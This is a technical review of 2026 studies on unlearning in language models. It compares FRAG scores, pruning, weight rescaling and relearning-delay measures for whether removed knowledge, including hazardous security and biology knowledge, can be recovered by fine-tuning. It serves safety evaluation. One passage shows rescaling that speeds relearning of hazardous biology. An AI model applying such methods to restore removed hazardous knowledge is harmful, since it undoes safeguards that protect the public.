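In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning methods can move a language model's weights by similar distances yet allow very different amounts of recovery. They tested a one-billion-weight Llama on TOFU and averaged the results over the benchmark's three forget-set sizes. RMU moved the weights by 0.769 and NPO by 0.748, but after relearning, extraction strength rose by 0.420 for RMU and 0.122 for NPO.

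They propose measuring where the change falls. For a weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that input on forget text and on retain text. The weight's importance to each kind of text is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, compares these two patterns with the squared weight change:

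$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos\!\big(F,(\Delta W)^2\big)-\cos\!\big(R,(\Delta W)^2\big)$$

The score is high when the largest changes fall on weights that matter more for forget text. Random noise spread over the whole network scores low because it changes these weights and the others equally.

The reason this might predict resistance comes from how a layer learns. Its output is $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so the gradient of the loss $L$ for one weight is

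$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j$$

If input $j$ is zero on all retain text, this gradient is zero. Training on retain text alone then can't undo what unlearning did to the weight. Forget text makes the input active again, so this doesn't protect against someone who has some of the forget data.

In practice, the inputs are usually small on retain text rather than exactly zero. Plain gradient descent would move the protected weights slowly, but Adam partly rescales small gradients and could move them much faster. Training could also restore an answer by changing other weights, without changing the protected ones.

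#### Prediction on TOFU

The next table gives results for the one-billion-weight model. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength after training on retain data, forget data or both, and utility is measured before relearning. FRAG values are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Distance | FRAG | Recovery, retain | Recovery, forget | Recovery, both | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | – | −0.001 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
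| GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.318 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.205 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 0.637 | 0.56 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.113 | 0.49 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.49 |

Across 30 models (five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes), higher FRAG scores went with less recovery after training on both kinds of data, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Excluding the pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed around the same idea changed the correlations to −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

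FRAG doesn't explain the contrast between RMU and NPO, however. RMU's score is slightly higher, which wrongly predicts that it should be more resistant than NPO. The scores rank all three gradient-trained methods in the table in the reverse order of their actual resistance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates pruning from dense methods, which change most weights a little, much better than it ranks the dense methods.

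The correlations may also depend heavily on differences between forget-set sizes. Four methods remain after averaging over those sizes and excluding gradient ascent and Forget-Retain Pruning. Across them, the rank correlation between FRAG and recovery is only −0.2 on the smaller model and has the wrong sign, +0.4, on the larger one. Four methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone choosing between NPO and RMU shouldn't rely on FRAG.

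#### Forget-Retain Pruning

Forget-Retain Pruning applies the same idea by setting to zero the weights that matter for forget text, matter little for retain text, and are large enough that removing them has an effect. Chen and colleagues used it to remove computer security knowledge from Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy on WMDP's security questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and was 41.7% after further training on retain data. The same training raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2% in the model unlearned with RMU.

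Forget-Retain Pruning also reduced general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it to 78.2%. Part of the drop on security questions could therefore come from a broader loss of ability. On TOFU, the pruned model in the table also kept less utility than the reference. Training on both kinds of data raised the pruned model's extraction strength by 0.102, compared with 0.007 for the reference. The pruned model still had an advantage in relearning, so by that standard the pruning hadn't fully removed the material.

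As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of the same Qwen model until it had moved nearly as far as the pruned one. The noisy model had forgotten almost nothing, with security accuracy still at 56.2%, and retain training lowered that by 2.7 points. A tester looking only at distance and recovery would have rated it as highly resistant.

### Information and relearning speed

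Deeb and Roger define removal by the information left in the weights, while many relearning tests measure how quickly a model relearns. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the absence of information doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

The simplest example is a model with one weight, $a$, whose output is $aX$. The input $X$ is either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is $X$. At $a=0$ the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The squared loss is $\frac12(a-1)^2$, so its gradient at zero is −1, and a single step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1, where every output is correct. One step is enough because the input already contains the answer.

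In a slightly larger model, with output $abX$, learning speed can vary while the information stays at zero. At $a=0$ and $b=1$, one step is again enough to learn the answer. When both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never learns it.

In a third example, a model retains a secret but relearns it hardly faster than a model that never saw it. A single weight starts at zero and takes one training step towards a secret label of −1 or 1. Later steps on harmless examples pull the weight back towards zero. With a step size of 0.5 and five harmless steps, the weight ends at 0.0156 times the label. The loss on the secret is then 0.484, compared with 0.5 for a model that never saw it, so relearning takes about as long as learning from scratch. But the weight still has the same sign as the label, so anyone who inspects it can recover the label exactly.

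Rosati and colleagues also change how quickly real models recover after unlearning by rescaling some of a transformer's weights against each other. The rescaling leaves every output the same but changes the path that gradient descent follows. In one run with a small BERT model, it cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to two models with 6.9 billion weights, one of which had never trained on documents that a filter flagged as hazardous. Before rescaling, the filtered model learned hazardous biology more slowly than the unfiltered one. After rescaling, it reached 69.3% on the questions used for training, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling the unfiltered model instead made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against fine-tuning.

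That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the results. On questions held out from training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model in its original form scored 60.0%. The difference is uncertain because each model had only three runs and the filtered model's score had a standard deviation of five points. Still, held-out questions are the better test of knowledge that was already in the weights.

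The argument doesn't refute Deeb and Roger's test, because their facts are independent, while in the one-weight example a single training item reveals the rule for every other item. The argument does separate two parts of the definition of removal. Held-out facts can show whether information remains, and relearning speed measures how much effort recovery takes. An unlearned model might relearn faster than the reference only because its weights have a different scale, even if no information about the forget set remains. A difference in speed is better evidence of suppression if it persists across several training settings and appears on held-out facts.

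### Relearning delay

Counting the steps until a model reaches some accuracy throws away most of the relearning curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the excess loss over the whole curve instead:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)-L_{\text{forget}}^{*}\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps of relearning and $L_{\text{forget}}^{*}$ is the lowest loss it can reach. A model that starts with a high forget loss or recovers slowly has a large delay.

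For a convex loss, Tran and Woo bound the delay by the starting excess loss times the condition number $\kappa$, which is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. For example, when the curvature is fixed, each step of gradient descent leaves at most a fraction $1-1/\kappa$ of the excess loss. The fractions of the starting excess that remain after each step, counting the start as 1, then add up to at most $\kappa$. A starting excess of 2 and a condition number of 100 would limit the delay to 200.

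This is an upper bound, so a large value doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Neural network losses also aren't convex, and the experiments cover image classification and image generation, not language models. Tran and Woo use the measure to derive a method that combines gradient ascent with a step that repeatedly shrinks the weights and mixes in random noise, while ordinary training protects the retain set. It therefore resembles the noise-based method that worked for Siddiqui and colleagues.

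The delay is a flawed measure of removal, especially after gradient ascent. Raising the forget loss far above the reference's level increases the delay even if the weights still hold all the information, and a wrecked model could have the longest delay. Maximising the delay can therefore encourage over-forgetting, which makes an unlearned model easy to recognise.

The measure is more useful when the tester subtracts the delay of a retrained reference that goes through the same relearning. A clearly negative difference means the unlearned model relearns faster than the reference, which suggests suppression. A difference near zero is consistent with removal if utility is intact and held-out facts don't return. A large positive difference is a reason to check the model for damage.
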